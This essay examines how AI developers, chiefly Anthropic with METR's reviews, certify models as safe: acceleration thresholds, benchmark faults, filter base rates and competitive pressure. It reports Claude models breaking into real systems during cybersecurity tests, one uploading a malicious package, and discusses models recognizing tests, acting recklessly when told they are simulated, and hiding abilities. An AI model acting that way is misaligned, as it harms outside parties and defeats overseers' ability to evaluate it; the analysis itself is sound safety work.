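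Anthropic may still have been right that it had not crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and found it only plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it hadn't. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic had also warned in the public report that it was less confident than before. METR mainly criticized the public wording for understating the acceleration and hiding how close the call was.

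The two thresholds put the burden of proof in different places. If Anthropic had treated acceleration as it treated weapons risk in 2025, it would have had to show in August that acceleration was sufficiently far below a factor of two, and an estimate of 1.97 plainly isn't. The acceleration threshold requires the company to observe or expect a doubling, which leaves it more room to conclude that the threshold hasn't been reached.

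Better measurements might not have settled the matter by autumn either. Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, while other assumptions that mostly fitted the data about as well gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) read METR's public findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. With estimates this varied, a cutoff at exactly two will produce disputes whenever the true factor is near it.

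Outside review reduces the risk that a developer judges its own model too leniently, but the developer still supplies most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of a different part of the August report, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but removed nothing. Readers of such reviews are therefore trusting METR's judgment on evidence they can't see. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but receives access and computing credit from AI companies, according to *Anthropic is rapidly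 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

A test can also go wrong because of its environment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Someone had in effect wrongly certified the test environment as isolated, which is another negative claim. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), recent cybersecurity incidents were among Anthropic's reasons for raising its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. More testing is therefore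 not always the cautious choice until someone has checked that the environment is isolated.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, had the opposite fault. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These are wrong rejections of programs, but if a developer used the same tests to show that a model lacked a dangerous skill, they would make the model look less capable and could lead to a wrong certification. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes them look more capable than they are. Because the two faults push the score in opposite directions, the direction of the overall error is unclear.

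### When the model recognizes the test

All these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in testing. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. It also warns that models may be better at covert action than it thinks.

Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 1% of real cases, but it recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in them. Testers will then see the dangerous behavior in only 0.1% of tests. By the rule of three, 300 tests without the behavior would normally give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but here the bound is about 10%. If the model recognizes every test, running more tests provides no further evidence about the true rate.

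Believing that it is being tested can also make a model look worse. In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. They might have stopped if they had believed that real companies were involved, although the incidents don't prove it. Testers who tell a model that its environment is simulated may therefore learn little about how careful it would be in a real one.

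Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. A model that deliberately hid its abilities would be harder to evaluate, because failing a capability test would not be evidence that it lacked the capability.

### Whether anyone can measure precision and recall here

Companies mostly can't measure how often their release decisions wrongly certify a model as safe. A company might release only a dozen models before its testing methods change completely. Even if all 12 proved safe, up to about 22% of certificates issued this way could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. That estimate also assumes that someone would notice a wrong certificate. A model may have a dangerous capability that nobody has yet tried to use, or a criminal may use it without anyone tracing the harm back to the model.

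Past releases are also a poor guide to the base rate. Each generation is more capable than the last, so the share of models that are safe under ordinary safeguards probably falls over time. A developer who estimated precision from older models would then overestimate it for the next one.

Recall is even harder to measure, because it requires knowing whether models that developers restricted or never released were safe. Axios reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release an internal system called "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than its best public model. Outsiders may never learn whether a release would have been safe. Anthropic's plan to keep evaluating Claude Opus 4 could in principle have revealed a wrong rejection. But once the next model gets the same precautionary rating, a developer has little reason to spend money finding out whether the earlier one needed it.

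Parts of the process are easier to measure. Developers can count how many planted capabilities their testers find, re-examine old models with new methods to see whether earlier certificates were right, and compare forecasts with what happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, far below METR's estimate. A long record of such comparisons would help a company that bases thresholds on forecasts, though one missed forecast shows little.

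Filters handle so many requests that developers can measure their errors precisely, but the share of flagged requests that are dangerous depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. Then only about one in a thousand flagged requests is dangerous. The filter may still be worth using if a blocked request is a minor nuisance and a missed one could help someone kill thousands of people. However, its flags would be a poor basis for banning users automatically.

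### Lighter checks or stricter ones

One argument for lighter checks is that strict ones also do harm. A vaccine researcher may get no answer to a question that resembles one about weapons. If a company delays a model by three months, everyone the model would have helped waits three months, most of whom had nothing to do with the danger.

Developers also argue that competitors won't wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone and would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February policy, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

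The prospect that a rival will soon offer the same dangerous capability is a weaker reason to release a doubtful model than it seems. Holding the model back would prevent less harm, but the public would also lose less from the delay, because the rival's model will provide many of the same benefits. The harm to the public from wrongly releasing the model, relative to the harm from wrongly withholding it, may therefore hardly change, while the developer's own loss of customers and income grows. That loss is real, and a careful company that goes bankrupt can't influence anyone, but it should count as a cost to the company. The argument also fails for a developer whose model is ahead of all the others, since nobody else is yet offering the capability.

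This argument is even weaker against safeguards that only slow a model down or block a few topics. Customers seldom choose a model for its answers on blocked topics such as nerve agents.

The strongest reason for strictness is that some releases can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model from its website within hours, but if someone steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they can run it indefinitely without the company's filters. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures therefore include more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

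However, a strict release check can miss the company's own use of the model. Brinsa points out that laboratory staff may already be using an unreleased model to help build its successor. For a danger such as accelerating AI research, that internal use matters more than a public launch, and refusing to release the model does not prevent it. The check has to come before employees start using the model, when the company has had the least time to test it.
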